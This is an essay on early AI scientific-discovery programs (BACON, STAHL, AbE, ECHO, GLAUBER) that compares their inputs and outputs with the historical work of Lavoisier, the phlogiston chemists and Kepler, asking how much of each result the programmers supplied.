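This example is close to what BACON's builders did. For BACON.4's runs on chemistry, Simon and colleagues supplied the name of an element, the name of a compound it forms and the weight of the element used. The program could then read off the weight of the compound and the volumes of the element and the compound as gases. Both volumes were "under standard conditions", so people had already made Lavoisier's correction, or had calculated figures that did not need one.

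The data had no column for density. The program kept the element and compound fixed, varied the weight and found three constant ratios. One was the weight of the element divided by its volume, which Simon and colleagues identify as its density. When the program examined other compounds and elements, it found that this ratio depends on the element but not on the compound. For example, hydrogen that forms water has the same density as hydrogen that forms ammonia. The program then treated density as an intrinsic property of the element.

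So the reply that the ratio was not an input is correct. Finding that the ratio does not depend on the compound also takes a little more than a single division, because the finding covers several experiments. But whoever wrote "hydrogen" in the rows for both water and ammonia had already decided that the gas was the same in both. In the 1780s, deciding this took some checking. Lavoisier distinguished pure hydrogen, which burns with a white flame, from hydrogen containing carbon, which burns with a blue one.

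BACON.4 also used density in its run on Archimedes' law. The program received the names of objects, their materials (such as gold or silver), the volume of a liquid, and the combined volume of the liquid and object. It must also have had the objects' weights, although the published summary does not list them. The program itself calculated each object's volume, then assigned a density to each material. People supplied even less about volume here, but the program still relied on the label "gold", just as it relied on the label "hydrogen".

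The published chemistry example for the later program BACON.6 included no volumes. Langley and colleagues gave the program the names of two elements and their compound, and the weights of the two elements, so it could not compute a density. They state openly that the programmer provides the relevant variables. But in his laboratory, Lavoisier often calculated the weight of a gas by multiplying its volume by a density constant, so a table like BACON.6's can depend on these constants without showing them.

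The figures in BACON.6's table are also much more accurate than Lavoisier's. In the table, one part of nitrogen by weight combines with 1.14 parts of oxygen to form nitric oxide, and with 0.57 and 2.28 parts to form two other gases. These amounts of oxygen are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 4, and the program finds their common divisor. Lavoisier thought that nitric oxide contained nearly two parts of oxygen to one of nitrogen.

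BACON.4's search for common divisors would have had similar trouble with Lavoisier's densities. Simon and colleagues illustrate the search with densities of 0.0446 for hydrogen, 0.715 for oxygen and 0.625 for nitrogen. The hydrogen value goes into the other two 16 and 14 times, and these whole numbers are the atomic weights of oxygen and nitrogen. Lavoisier's density for hydrogen goes into his densities for oxygen and nitrogen about 13.9 and 12.3 times. The regularity is real, but his density for hydrogen was too high for anyone to see it in his figures.

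### Who supplied what

BACON found that weight divided by volume is constant for each gas, calculated that constant, and found that it stays the same from one compound to another. People chose to record weights and volumes. They also gave the program the names of the gases and data free of errors from damp, impurities and leaks, with volumes already adjusted to one temperature and pressure. Of its findings, BACON deserves the least credit for the ratio itself, because its rules compute this first when given one column of weights and one of volumes.

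Lavoisier deserves little credit for the ratio either. His book defines specific gravity in passing, as weight divided by "magnitude", and the appendix lists it for substances from hammered gold to mare's milk. The builders of BACON.4 compared their program's results with those of Joseph Proust and Amedeo Avogadro, who came after Lavoisier, and did not say that they had repeated his work. Lavoisier and Meusnier spent years getting gases into a state in which the familiar ratio would stay constant, which BACON.4 did not do.

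The corrected volumes are the weaker part of the case against the program, since it could probably have managed without them given pressures and temperatures. The names of the gases are harder to replace. A program could sort unlabelled samples by density, as in the example, and it would deserve credit for telling oxygen from azotic gas. But it would fail to separate carbon dioxide from nitrous oxide, which have almost exactly the same density, even though carbon dioxide puts out a candle and nitrous oxide makes it burn more brightly.

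## Programs that re-ran the dispute over phlogiston

The name "oxygen" in BACON.4's chemistry tables comes from the winning side of a long dispute about burning. Around 1700 the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory that everything that burns contains phlogiston, a substance that escapes as fire. He thought that metals also contained phlogiston, and that a metal heated in air lost it and left a powder called a calx, now called an oxide. Heating the calx with charcoal, which he thought was rich in phlogiston, put the phlogiston back and restored the metal. Lavoisier held instead that a burning body takes in oxygen from the air, and that charcoal restores the metal by carrying oxygen away from the calx. So Stahl regarded the metal as a compound of calx and phlogiston, while Lavoisier regarded the calx as a compound of metal and oxygen.

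Chang argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that the move to Lavoisier's system was slower and less unanimous than the sudden, almost complete change by about 1790 that many historians have described. He lists two dozen people who resisted the system, accepted only parts of it, or attacked it later. Some had good reasons. Cavendish pointed out in 1784 that adding oxygen to a body is equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water, which would explain why a calx weighs more than its metal. He kept phlogiston because he thought it explained the phenomena "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. Lavoisier's theory also needed caloric, his matter of heat, which was no easier to observe than phlogiston.

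The two sides disagreed about which substances exist and which are compounds, so a program that re-runs their dispute needs a source for its list of substances.

### Two runs of STAHL

In *A Theory of Historical Discovery*, Zytkow and Simon (1986) described STAHL, a program that works out what substances consist of. They claimed more for it than Simon's group had claimed for BACON. STAHL was supposed to follow the paths that chemists had actually taken, including the wrong turns. Zytkow and Simon fed it reactions in roughly the order in which chemists had learned of them, so that its earlier conclusions became part of the input for later ones. They hoped this would keep them from slipping in assumptions to suit a particular result.

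The input is a list of reactions. Each entry names the substances that went in and the substances that came out, but gives no amounts. STAHL has three main rules:

- If A and B combine to form C, or C breaks up into A and B, conclude that C consists of A and B.
- If a substance appears on both sides of a reaction, cancel it.
- If the components of a substance are already known, replace the substance with its components.

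The table shows how these rules lead from one pair of reactions to a phlogiston account and from another pair to an oxygen account. "Fixed air" is carbon dioxide.

| Step | Phlogiston run | Oxygen run |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction supplied | charcoal + air → phlogiston + ash + air | calx of lead → lead + oxygen |
| First conclusion | Charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash | Calx of lead consists of lead and oxygen |
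| Second reaction supplied | calx of iron + charcoal + air → iron + ash + air | calx of lead + charcoal → lead + fixed air |
| After replacing and cancelling | calx of iron + phlogiston → iron | oxygen + charcoal → fixed air |
| Second conclusion | Iron consists of calx of iron and phlogiston | Fixed air consists of charcoal and oxygen |

In the phlogiston run, the program cancels the air in the first reaction and infers the components of charcoal. In the second reaction, it cancels the air, replaces charcoal with phlogiston and ash, and cancels the ash. The oxygen run works the same way, except that the program replaces the calx of lead and cancels the lead.

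In both runs, the first conclusion mostly restates the first reaction. The second takes some reasoning, because we can't work out what iron or fixed air consists of from either reaction alone.

### Why the runs came out differently

The rules were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain why one ended with phlogiston and the other with oxygen. The difference comes from the substances that Zytkow and Simon listed, which included "phlogiston" in the first reaction of one run and "oxygen" in the first reaction of the other.

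To apply the removal test, we delete only "phlogiston". The first reaction then reduces to charcoal → ash. STAHL's rules cannot add a missing ingredient. When one substance remains on each side, the program infers that the two are identical, so it would infer that charcoal is ash. It could then cancel charcoal against ash in the second reaction and infer that iron is identical to its calx.

The other entries in the lists also reflect what chemists of each period thought had happened. Zytkow and Simon gave STAHL a further phlogiston example, in which charcoal and litharge form lead and ash. Litharge is an oxide of lead, so this is nearly the same operation as the second reaction of the oxygen run, but the phlogiston list gives ash as the other product and the oxygen list gives fixed air. The lists differ partly because chemists did not recognise fixed air as a product of burning charcoal until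 the second half of the eighteenth century, once someone had learned to collect the gas.

Zytkow and Simon explained that they listed phlogiston as a product because early chemists saw fire leave the burning body and had little doubt that it was some kind of matter. This is a good defence of STAHL as a model of how Stahl's followers reasoned, but it doesn't support crediting the program with the idea of phlogiston.

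Zytkow and Simon also conceded that the oxygen run does not quite match Lavoisier's theory, because it omits caloric, which he thought combined with an "oxygen principle" to form oxygen gas. When they included caloric in five reactions, STAHL could draw no conclusions. One of the five was calx of lead + caloric → lead + oxygen gas, which has two substances on each side and none in common to cancel. After they told the program what Lavoisier thought oxygen gas consisted of, it replaced the gas with those components, cancelled the caloric, and concluded that the calx consists of lead and the oxygen principle.

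Lavoisier had reached that idea by comparing many reactions. Those that took in heat often gave off a gas, and those that took in a gas often gave off heat. STAHL could not have found this pattern, because it cannot represent that a substance is a gas.

The order of the reactions mattered much less. If we reverse the two reactions in either run, the program cannot yet use the first one, so it stores that reaction, learns from the second, then returns to the first and reaches the same conclusions.

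The order in which STAHL received facts did temporarily affect its conclusions in a run on copper. The program worked from the premises that copper and vitriolic acid (sulphuric acid) form sulphurous acid and vitriol of copper (copper sulphate), and that sulphurous acid consists of vitriolic acid and phlogiston. It replaced the sulphurous acid with its components, cancelled the vitriolic acid, and concluded that copper consists of vitriol of copper and phlogiston. A phlogiston theorist would have rejected this, because phlogiston theory held that vitriol of copper was a compound of the acid and the calx of copper. If STAHL is given that composition beforehand, it replaces the vitriol as well and reaches the orthodox conclusion that copper consists of its calx and phlogiston. If it is given the composition later and detects a contradiction, it returns to the original reactions and corrects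 the error.

The rules do explain why chemists on both sides of the dispute made similar mistakes. STAHL cancels a substance that appears on both sides of a reaction, even if some of it has been used up. It therefore leaves out the air in burning, as the early phlogiston theorists did. Around 1810 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Louis Jacques Thénard, who followed Lavoisier, made the same kind of mistake with water. Potassium reacts with water to give caustic potash and hydrogen, and some water is usually left over. The two chemists concluded that potassium was a compound of potash and hydrogen, and STAHL reaches the same conclusion by cancelling the water.

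STAHL could avoid the mistake by cancelling only equal amounts, but it would need measurements to do so. The program reproduces the same kind of error on both sides of the dispute, which is the best evidence that it captures something about how these chemists reasoned.

The rules do not favour either theory. In the 1790s the Finnish chemist Johan Gadolin proposed a compromise in which a metal turning into a calx takes in the oxygen principle and gives up no phlogiston, while the oxygen gas releases its caloric. When Zytkow and Simon worked this scheme through STAHL's rules, the two sides of the equation cancelled completely, which the program treats as confirmation. STAHL cannot compare whole theories, so it could not have identified the best of the three.

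Zytkow and Simon seem to go too far in questioning Lavoisier's claim that exact measurements were necessary to prove his theory. They questioned it because STAHL reached an oxygen account without any weights. But the oxygen run began with the statement that calx of lead breaks up into lead and oxygen, which was a large part of what Lavoisier had to prove. Weighing also helped chemists write reactions without leftover ingredients. If an experimenter heats iron with too much sulphur, some sulphur is left at the end. STAHL would cancel the sulphur on both sides of the reaction and infer that iron and iron sulphide are the same substance.

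### Merging and splitting substances

Although STAHL cannot introduce phlogiston or oxygen, it can revise the list of substances in two smaller ways.

STAHL can infer that two names refer to the same substance. If it has two decompositions of a compound that differ in only one component, it treats the differing components as identical. Zytkow and Simon gave it as input that iron and vitriolic acid produce vitriol of iron and inflammable air (hydrogen), while calx of iron and the same acid produce only the vitriol. STAHL inferred from the second reaction that the vitriol consists of calx and acid, and then from the first that iron consists of calx and inflammable air. It already represented iron as calx and phlogiston, so it identified inflammable air with phlogiston. Cavendish and others had reached this conclusion in the 1760s.

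STAHL can also split one substance into two. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury without charcoal and got mercury and a new gas, which Lavoisier later named oxygen. This was awkward for phlogiston theorists, who thought that a calx needed a source of phlogiston to become a metal. It also caused a problem for STAHL, which had now inferred that mercury consists of its calx and phlogiston, and that the calx consists of mercury and oxygen. Together these imply that mercury contains mercury, so replacing each substance with its components never ends.

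STAHL counts its replacements and stops when there are too many. It then keeps the conclusion that came directly from a reaction and revises the one that took more reasoning. Here, the revision made the calx inside mercury a different substance from the red powder. The programmer had to supply the name "calx-of-mercury-proper" for it. Phlogiston theorists made much the same distinction, and the program could then reproduce their theory as far as Cavendish's final version.

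The program deserves some credit for these revisions, because nobody had programmed in the ideas that inflammable air was phlogiston or that there were two kinds of calx. The revisions also suggest why better data did not automatically lead chemists to oxygen, since a program that began with phlogiston could incorporate Priestley's experiment and still keep phlogiston.

### A substance that nobody had named

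STAHL could not propose an extra ingredient by itself. In *Abduction and World Model Revision*, O'Rorke, Morris and Schulenburg (1989) tried to build a program that could. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, as when we see a wet street and suspect that it has rained. Their program, AbE, works backwards from an observation through a set of general rules. If it reaches a statement that it can neither prove nor find among its facts, it can adopt that statement as a hypothesis.

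AbE held a small theory of physics and chemistry. In words, its main rules were:

- The weight of an object goes up or down with its amount.
- The amount of a compound is the sum of the amounts of its components.
- A quantity may change because a process is acting on it, or because another quantity on which it depends has changed.
- Burning reduces the phlogiston in charcoal, and calcination (turning a metal into its calx) reduces the phlogiston in mercury.

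These rules work well for charcoal. *Theory Formation by Abduction*, a longer report by O'Rorke, Morris and Schulenburg (1990), describes how AbE explained why charcoal gets lighter as it burns. They gave the program the premise that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash, and it produced the explanation that the weight falls because burning drives out the phlogiston.

The anomaly was that mercury gets heavier as it turns into red calx. O'Rorke and colleagues deleted the rules about phlogiston before giving this observation to their program, AbE, which then built a chain of possible explanations. The weight could be rising because the amount is rising, and the amount could be rising because the calx is a compound and one of its components is increasing. That component could be increasing because some process is adding to it, and the only process on the list of facts was calcination.

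AbE had no facts that confirmed the last few steps, so it adopted them as hypotheses. It proposed that the red calx is a compound, that it has a component not yet identified, and that calcination adds more of this component. The component appears in the program's output only as a numbered placeholder. O'Rorke and colleagues compare this to Lavoisier's insight that calcination adds something to the metal. They point out that neither STAHL nor its successor STAHLp could have proposed an unidentified component. STAHLp can balance a reaction by adding a substance, but only one that has already appeared in its input.

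AbE went further than STAHL in one respect, by proposing an ingredient that was missing from its data. But people had made the proposal easy by giving the program only one process that could be at fault. The rule connecting weight with amount also leads almost directly from "heavier" to "something added".

That rule was also one of the main points in the dispute. Chang thinks phlogiston disappeared for good mainly because chemists gradually came to treat substances as building blocks that keep their weight through every reaction. Earlier chemists had often thought of some substances as "principles", which gave their properties to whatever they joined. Phlogiston was the principle that made things combustible or metallic, and its weight was of secondary importance. According to the abstract of *Scientific Explanation in the History of Chemistry*, a dissertation on the debate between Priestley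 and Lavoisier, Priestley did not accept Lavoisier's use of the conservation of mass to show that certain substances were simple. Starting a program with AbE's rules about weight therefore builds in much of the outlook that made Lavoisier's argument persuasive.

Deleting the phlogiston rules was another human contribution. O'Rorke and colleagues mention existing methods that could have listed the rules responsible for a false prediction, but a person or program would still have had to decide which of them to give up. The program could just as well have doubted that weight increases with amount.

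The deletion may not have been necessary for the hypothesis. AbE's laws allow several processes to act on one quantity at once, as when a bath fills from the tap while it empties through the drain. With the phlogiston rules still in place, the program could apparently have reasoned that calcination drives out phlogiston and adds something else. Several phlogiston theorists said this once they accepted the evidence about weight, and disagreed with Lavoisier about whether the added substance was water, fixed air or oxygen. AbE's hypothesis fits all of these views, and Lavoisier still needed Priestley's gas to identify the substance as oxygen.

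### Weighing two theories written by hand

Paul Thagard, who had reviewed the BACON group's book, built a program called ECHO to judge which theory was better, a question STAHL could not address. Thagard's *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* describes how ECHO computes coherence in a network of propositions. Each observation and hypothesis is a point in the network, with a number for how acceptable it is. A link between a hypothesis and an observation it explains raises both numbers, while a link between rival hypotheses lets each lower the other's number. ECHO updates the numbers until they settle. Theories do better if they explain more, need fewer assumptions, and resemble successful explanations elsewhere.

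Thagard used ECHO on Lavoisier's argument against phlogiston, and the result favoured the oxygen theory. But as O'Rorke and colleagues point out, ECHO receives both theories ready-made and only evaluates them. A person writes down the hypotheses, the observations, and what explains what.

A much simpler calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a theory scores 0.3 for every observation it explains, minus half of its rival's score. We list two observations: a flame in a closed vessel goes out, which the oxygen and phlogiston theories could both explain, and metals gain weight when they turn into calxes, which phlogiston theory could not explain. The scores settle at 0.6 for oxygen and 0 for phlogiston. Now we add that metals share certain properties. Phlogiston theorists explained this by saying that all metals contain phlogiston, and Lavoisier had no explanation. Both scores become 0.4,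 and one more observation that only phlogiston theory explains would put it ahead.

ECHO's real calculation is less crude, but it also depends on the list. Chang describes several observations that a phlogiston theorist would have wanted on that list. Gunpowder burns without surrounding air, although Lavoisier thought the heat of burning came from oxygen gas. Muriatic (hydrochloric) acid never yielded the oxygen that he thought every acid contained.

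Counting assumptions is also an unreliable way to judge which theory was simpler. The philosopher Andrew Pyle judged Lavoisier's account of burning simpler than the compromise theories because it involved three factors instead of four. Chang replies that Lavoisier also believed in a substance of light, and that some phlogiston theorists could do without caloric, so the count could easily favor their theories instead.

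Mangan and Palmer (1989), in *New science for old*, raised a different objection, that ECHO leaves out changes in the role of explanatory principles. This omission is a serious problem in the phlogiston case if Chang is right that chemists were changing their minds about what an explanation in chemistry should look like, because ECHO applies one standard to both theories.

ECHO is still useful. It was built to choose between theories, so it needed existing theories to compare. It makes an argument explicit enough for a critic to add the missing observations and rerun the program. But the verdict should be credited as much to the person who wrote the list as to the program.

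### Working from the chemists' own words

Researchers can use old journals instead of writing the propositions by hand. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, analysed texts that the Royal Society of London published from the 1750s to the 1800s. They used a topic model, a program that sorts words into groups according to which documents they occur in. They then linked documents with a similar mix of topics and studied the resulting network for each decade.

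In the 1780s one group of words had "air" at its centre. By the 1800s the corresponding group had "acid" at its centre and "oxygen" further out, and it no longer included "calx" or "phlogiston". The number of links between documents rose from about 30,000 to 63,000, and the boundaries between clusters of documents became less distinct. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb interpret this as a sign that ideas were mixing and that communication took more effort.

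The study mostly tracks categories that historians already knew. Before running the topic model, the researchers kept only the 2,337 documents that contained terms relevant to the discovery of oxygen. They took these terms from earlier research on the period's distinctive vocabulary and from Chang's work on why the concept of oxygen survived. They also chose the decades to cover the known transition. They did not tell the program to put "acid" at the centre, so its central place is a finding, and it fits the historical view that acidity was central to Lavoisier's thinking. But this result appeared only when they analysed each decade separately. When they added each decade to the ones before it, the labels stayed much the same.

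Some of the shift could also be renaming. Chemists who began to write "carbonic acid" instead of "fixed air" used "air" less and "acid" more without necessarily changing their minds about anything. The study was designed to track names, so this isn't an error, but it makes the shift weaker evidence of a change in categories. The texts are also all in English, so Lavoisier's French papers are missing.

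### Classes that a program formed itself

Langley, Zytkow, Simon and Bradshaw wrote two other programs about early chemistry, which differ greatly in how much people supplied. DALTON works out how many atoms of each element a molecule contains. Langley and colleagues settled the main questions of the phlogiston dispute before the run began by telling the program that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen and that these are elements. They also gave it the distinction between atoms and molecules, which John Dalton himself had not made. The program tried the simplest possibility first and concluded, as Dalton had, that a molecule of water contains one atom of each element.

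GLAUBER is the best counterexample to the claim that people always supply the categories. It received twelve facts of a kind that early chemists could collect by mixing and tasting. Four were reactions and eight were tastes, and all twelve fit into a small table:

| | Sodium hydroxide (bitter) | Potassium hydroxide (bitter) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrochloric acid (sour) | Sodium chloride (salty) | Potassium chloride (salty) |
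| Nitric acid (sour) | Sodium nitrate (salty) | Potassium nitrate (salty) |

The layout reveals the answer because it already puts the acids on one side and the alkalis on the other. GLAUBER had only a list, in which the substances' names were arbitrary labels.

GLAUBER looks for the word that occurs in the most facts of the same form. Here that was "salty", which occurred four times, so the program put the four salty substances into a class and replaced their names in the reactions with the class name. Several words then tied with two occurrences each, and GLAUBER picked sodium hydroxide at random. Two substances react with sodium hydroxide to form a member of the first class, so the program put those two into a second class. It put the two remaining substances into a third class. GLAUBER then checked whether each pattern held for every member of a class or only for some.

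The program arrived at the laws that every acid reacts with every alkali to form a salt, and that acids taste sour, alkalis taste bitter and salts taste salty. The names "acid", "alkali" and "salt" are ours, but the program grouped the substances into these classes itself. When Langley and colleagues added reactions involving metals, it also formed the broader class of bases, which contains metals and alkalis.

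If we delete the eight tastes in the removal test, the reactions are still enough to separate acids from alkalis, since each acid reacts with the same two partners. If we delete the reactions instead, the tastes give the same three classes, though not the law that connects them. GLAUBER therefore did not depend on one well-chosen kind of fact to form the classes.

GLAUBER still depended on people for much of its input. They decided to record tastes and reactions, and they recognised hydrochloric acid as the same substance in both of its reactions. They also deliberately simplified the example by supplying a complete set of facts with no exceptions, although they report testing the program on larger and less regular sets too. GLAUBER treats a missing fact as not yet observed, and it cannot use the information that two substances do not react.

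An extra column could have distorted the result more than a missing one. Both alkalis and all four salts in the table are white solids. If someone had recorded colours, "white" would have occurred six times, and GLAUBER would have first grouped the alkalis and salts into one class. It never undoes a class it has formed, so it would probably have ended with the law that acids react with some white substances to form other white substances.

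## Kepler's third law and the law of refraction: do the programs match the history?

The tables that earlier scientists worked from have survived for two of BACON's best-known rediscoveries, the law of refraction and Kepler's third law, and Heeffer compared them with the program's data. He chose these cases partly because Kepler worked on both problems and recorded his failures as well as his successes. He was also responding to the 1987 book by Simon's group, which claimed that earlier scientists had "essentially the same data" as BACON in both cases but misinterpreted them.

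Heeffer tests whether BACON explains how people found these laws and, separately, whether its method is enough to find laws at all.

### The sines that BACON.4 received

Light that enters water at a slant bends towards the perpendicular. If we measure both angles from the perpendicular, the sine of the angle in air divided by the sine of the angle in water is always about 1.33. The law of refraction is that this ratio is constant for any given pair of materials.

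BACON.4 received nine rows of data, covering three angles for each of three pairs of materials. The columns contained the sines of the angles rather than the angles. The program divided one column by the other and found a constant for each pair, so the search took one step. In a note that Heeffer quotes, the group explained that BACON.4 had no rules for trigonometry, so "we simply told the system to examine the sines".

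They added that a later version could arrive at the sine by itself. But BACON.5 received the lengths of a right-angled triangle's hypotenuse and the side opposite the angle, and dividing the second by the first gives the sine. Heeffer treats supplying these lengths as equivalent to supplying the sine. That seems right, although a geometer of Kepler's time would have worked with lengths in a diagram.

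Some of Heeffer's other objections matter less. The table lists light passing from a vacuum into water or oil, and nobody could do such experiments in the early seventeenth century. But air has almost the same refractive index as a vacuum, so using air would hardly change the numbers. The table also wrongly puts the larger angle in the water, but the ratio would be constant either way. Heeffer's copy of the table includes three impossible sines, all greater than 1. If they are also in the original, somebody must have calculated them.

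### Ptolemy's table leads to a different law

The figures that scientists really had came from Ptolemy, who measured refraction with a bronze instrument in about AD 160. His tables remained the main authority for many centuries. Heeffer looked for a formula that fits them and found a surprisingly simple one. If x is the angle in air in tens of degrees, the angle in water is

r = (33x − x²)/4

At 10°, x is 1 and the formula gives 32/4, or 8°. At 80°, it gives (264 − 64)/4, or 50°. These and the six values in between match Ptolemy's table exactly. Replacing 33 with 29 gives his table for air to glass, and replacing it with 39 gives his table for water to glass.

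Here are Ptolemy's angles in water beside those the law of refraction gives for a ratio of 1.333. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Angle in air | Ptolemy's angle in water | Law of refraction | Ratio of sines | Angle in water ÷ angle in air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8.0° | 7.5° | 1.25 | 0.800 |
| 20° | 15.5° | 14.9° | 1.28 | 0.775 |
| 30° | 22.5° | 22.0° | 1.31 | 0.750 |
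| 40° | 29.0° | 28.8° | 1.33 | 0.725 |
| 50° | 35.0° | 35.1° | 1.34 | 0.700 |
| 60° | 40.5° | 40.5° | 1.33 | 0.675 |
| 70° | 45.5° | 44.8° | 1.32 | 0.650 |
| 80° | 50.0° | 47.6° | 1.29 | 0.625 |

Heeffer thinks that BACON.3 would have missed Ptolemy's formula but that an early version of BACON.5, which could fit polynomials, should have found it. BACON's ordinary rules, which compute ratios and test for straight lines, might have been enough, because the ratio in the last column falls by exactly 0.025 at every step.

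The group thought that earlier scientists had accepted loose fits and so missed laws that were in their data, and that one could simulate this by giving BACON a generous tolerance at first and a stricter one later. With Ptolemy's table, the opposite happens. Even if a program is given the sines, it accepts their ratio as constant only if it allows deviations of about 5 per cent from the average. At 4 per cent it rejects the true law, while Ptolemy's formula passes at any tolerance.

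The claim about "essentially the same data" is wrong for refraction. The difference matters because a program that worked perfectly on the historical table would have found the wrong law.

Ptolemy's refraction table is so regular because somebody smoothed it, so his formula describes a real regularity that people introduced. From one row to the next, the angle in water grows by 7.5°, then 7°, then 6.5°, with each increase half a degree smaller than the last. Babylonian astronomers had built tables with steadily shrinking steps since about 500 BC, and Heeffer thinks Ptolemy did the same. Ptolemy's French translator suspected that a later Greek or Arab editor smoothed the table.

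Kepler used a nearly identical table by Witelo, a thirteenth-century writer on optics, and noticed that its second differences were always 30 minutes of arc, or half a degree. He concluded that "Witelo laid his hand upon his refractions" to make them orderly. A curve-fitting program would find the same pattern, but Kepler took it as evidence of tampering because he had an opinion about what real measurements of refraction should look like, which BACON did not have.

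### Kepler's diagram

Kepler looked for the law of refraction in his 1604 book on optics. He started from the idea that the densities of two materials should be in the same ratio as some pair of lines in a drawing of the light's path. The drawing shows rays entering a vessel at different angles. A ray goes straight to the bottom if the vessel is empty, but if the vessel is full of water, the ray bends and lands closer to the point directly below where it entered.

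His first hypothesis was that these two distances along the bottom are always in the same ratio. The ratio is the tangent of the angle in water divided by the tangent of the angle in air. With Witelo's figures, it is 0.76 at 20° but only 0.21 at 80°, so Kepler rejected the hypothesis. Heeffer lists ten more hypotheses, which use other lines, squares, cubes and areas. Kepler rejected all of them and complained that he had been following "an almost blind plan of enquiry".

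A ratio that works was available in the same drawing. Draw a vertical line to one side of the point where the ray enters the water, so that the incoming ray crosses it. Then extend the bent ray backwards, in a straight line, until it crosses the same vertical line higher up. If the vertical line is 1 unit away, the lengths from the entry point to the two crossings are:

- 2.00 and 2.67 for a ray that arrives at 30°
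- 1.155 and 1.540 for a ray that arrives at 60°

The second length is 1.33 times the first in both cases. Each length is 1 divided by the sine of an angle, so this constant ratio is the law of refraction. The Dutch mathematician Willebrord Snell, after whom the law is often named, stated it in nearly this form in about 1621.

Heeffer therefore considers the real discovery to be the diagram and the hypothesis that some ratio of lines in it stays constant. He outlines a program that would generate such ratios and test them. It produces all eleven of Kepler's hypotheses and many others, but if both lines must start from the same point, only nine simple ratios remain. Heeffer does not dispute Simon's view that discovery is a search, but he objects to the idea that the search runs from a table of numbers to a law, since Kepler proposed a relation first and then checked it against the table.

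Heeffer's program would model Kepler's work better than BACON does. But crediting it with Kepler's representational choices raises the same problem, because a person would supply Kepler's diagram, just as a person supplied BACON.5 with two sides of a triangle. Its search would achieve somewhat more than BACON.5's, because it would have to choose among more lines.

Kepler had the diagram and the right kind of hypothesis but still missed the law of refraction, which also makes it harder to say that the diagram was the whole discovery. Heeffer calls this an unfortunate oversight. Whewell, the philosopher of the "happy thought", found it strange that someone drawing triangles for this purpose should miss the law.

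Kepler's data may be part of the explanation. According to Whewell, the rule Kepler settled for, which combined the angle with its secant, agreed with the observed refractions to within half a degree. The true law cannot fit Witelo's table that closely, because the ratio of the sines, which the law requires to be constant, would have to be below 1.30 at 80° but above 1.31 at 50°. If Kepler had tried the right pair of lines, he might have rejected them because they fitted worse than his own rule.

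Heeffer asks why the law of refraction took fifteen centuries to find if it was there in the data, and why several people then found it within a few decades. He answers that medieval writers on optics had first taught people to split a ray into perpendicular components. But Ptolemy's table would mislead anyone who trusted it, so bad data could also explain the long delay.

Thomas Harriot, who knew the law of refraction about twenty years before Snell, would be a good test of these explanations. According to Cosmos Magazine's *Refracted Glory*, he measured the angles himself and left scores of manuscript pages that show how he worked. Heeffer reports that no scholar has found signs of data-driven induction in the work of Harriot, Snell or Descartes. The lack of such signs is weak evidence in Descartes's case, because he took care to hide how he had found the law. Heeffer thinks he deduced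 it from Kepler's drawing, while other historians have suggested that it came from a study of curves or from an instrument for measuring refraction.

### Distances from the Sun

BACON's data on the planets are much closer to the historical record. The next table compares the figures that BACON.3 received or calculated with Heeffer's list of Kepler's distances and with the daily motions that Kepler published. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun. The daily motion is the average angle, in degrees, that a planet covers in a day as seen from the Sun. The last column uses only Kepler's figures, with the period P in years.

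| Planet | Distance, BACON.3 | Distance, Kepler | Daily motion, BACON.3 | Daily motion, Kepler | D³/P², Kepler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.388 | 4.091 | 4.092 | 1.007 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.724 | 1.600 | 1.602 | 1.003 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 1.001 |
| Jupiter | 5.199 | 5.200 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.999 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 9.510 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.991 |

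Heeffer accepts that the distances are the same for practical purposes. (He also lists distances as Tycho Brahe's, but they are almost identical to modern values, so Kepler's are the safer comparison.) BACON.3's other input was the angle between a planet and a fixed star, as seen from the Sun, at various times. The program used these angles to calculate how far the planet moves in a day. Heeffer objects that Kepler's book has no table like this.

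He is right about the separate angles but not about the daily motions. Kepler's *Summary of Astronomical Theory Necessary for the Study of the Heavenly Harmonies*, a chapter of the book in which Kepler announced the third law, lists the mean daily motion of every planet. Converted from minutes and seconds of arc to degrees, these values agree with BACON.3's to within about 0.002 degrees. Kepler's own distances and periods also give a value of D³/P² that is constant to within 1 per cent. A program could therefore have found the law from the tables in Kepler's book.

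But those tables already depended on a model of the solar system. Vulpiani and Baldovin make this point about distance and period, and it applies equally to BACON.3's angles, because nobody has observed a planet from the Sun. Kepler explains that one must first remove the apparent motion caused by observing from the Earth. The course notes *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), from Tufts University, call the distances "scarcely data". Astronomers had to infer them by triangulation, which made sense only once they assumed that the planets go round the Sun.

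We can apply the removal test by replacing the orbital periods with something we can observe from the Earth, the time a planet takes to return to the same position relative to the Sun. In order of distance from the Sun, this takes about 116 days for Mercury, 584 for Venus, 780 for Mars, 399 for Jupiter and 378 for Saturn. The Earth has no such period, so its row disappears. The times rise and then fall as distance increases, so BACON's rules for columns that rise or fall together do not apply.

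BACON's table needs a slightly weaker model than Copernicus's theory. In *Harmonies of the World* (1939), an English translation of part of his book, Kepler tells readers who cannot believe that the Earth moves that they can use Brahe's system instead. In that system the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, so the distances from the Sun are the same. Only Ptolemy's system has to be rejected. The table therefore takes for granted that distances are measured from the Sun, but not that the Earth moves.

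### March to May 1618

Kepler dated his discovery precisely but did not explain it. He writes that the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, but that he made a mistake in the calculation and rejected it. He returned to it on 15 May, and this time it agreed so well with his seventeen years of work on Brahe's observations that he thought he was dreaming, or had assumed what he wanted to prove.

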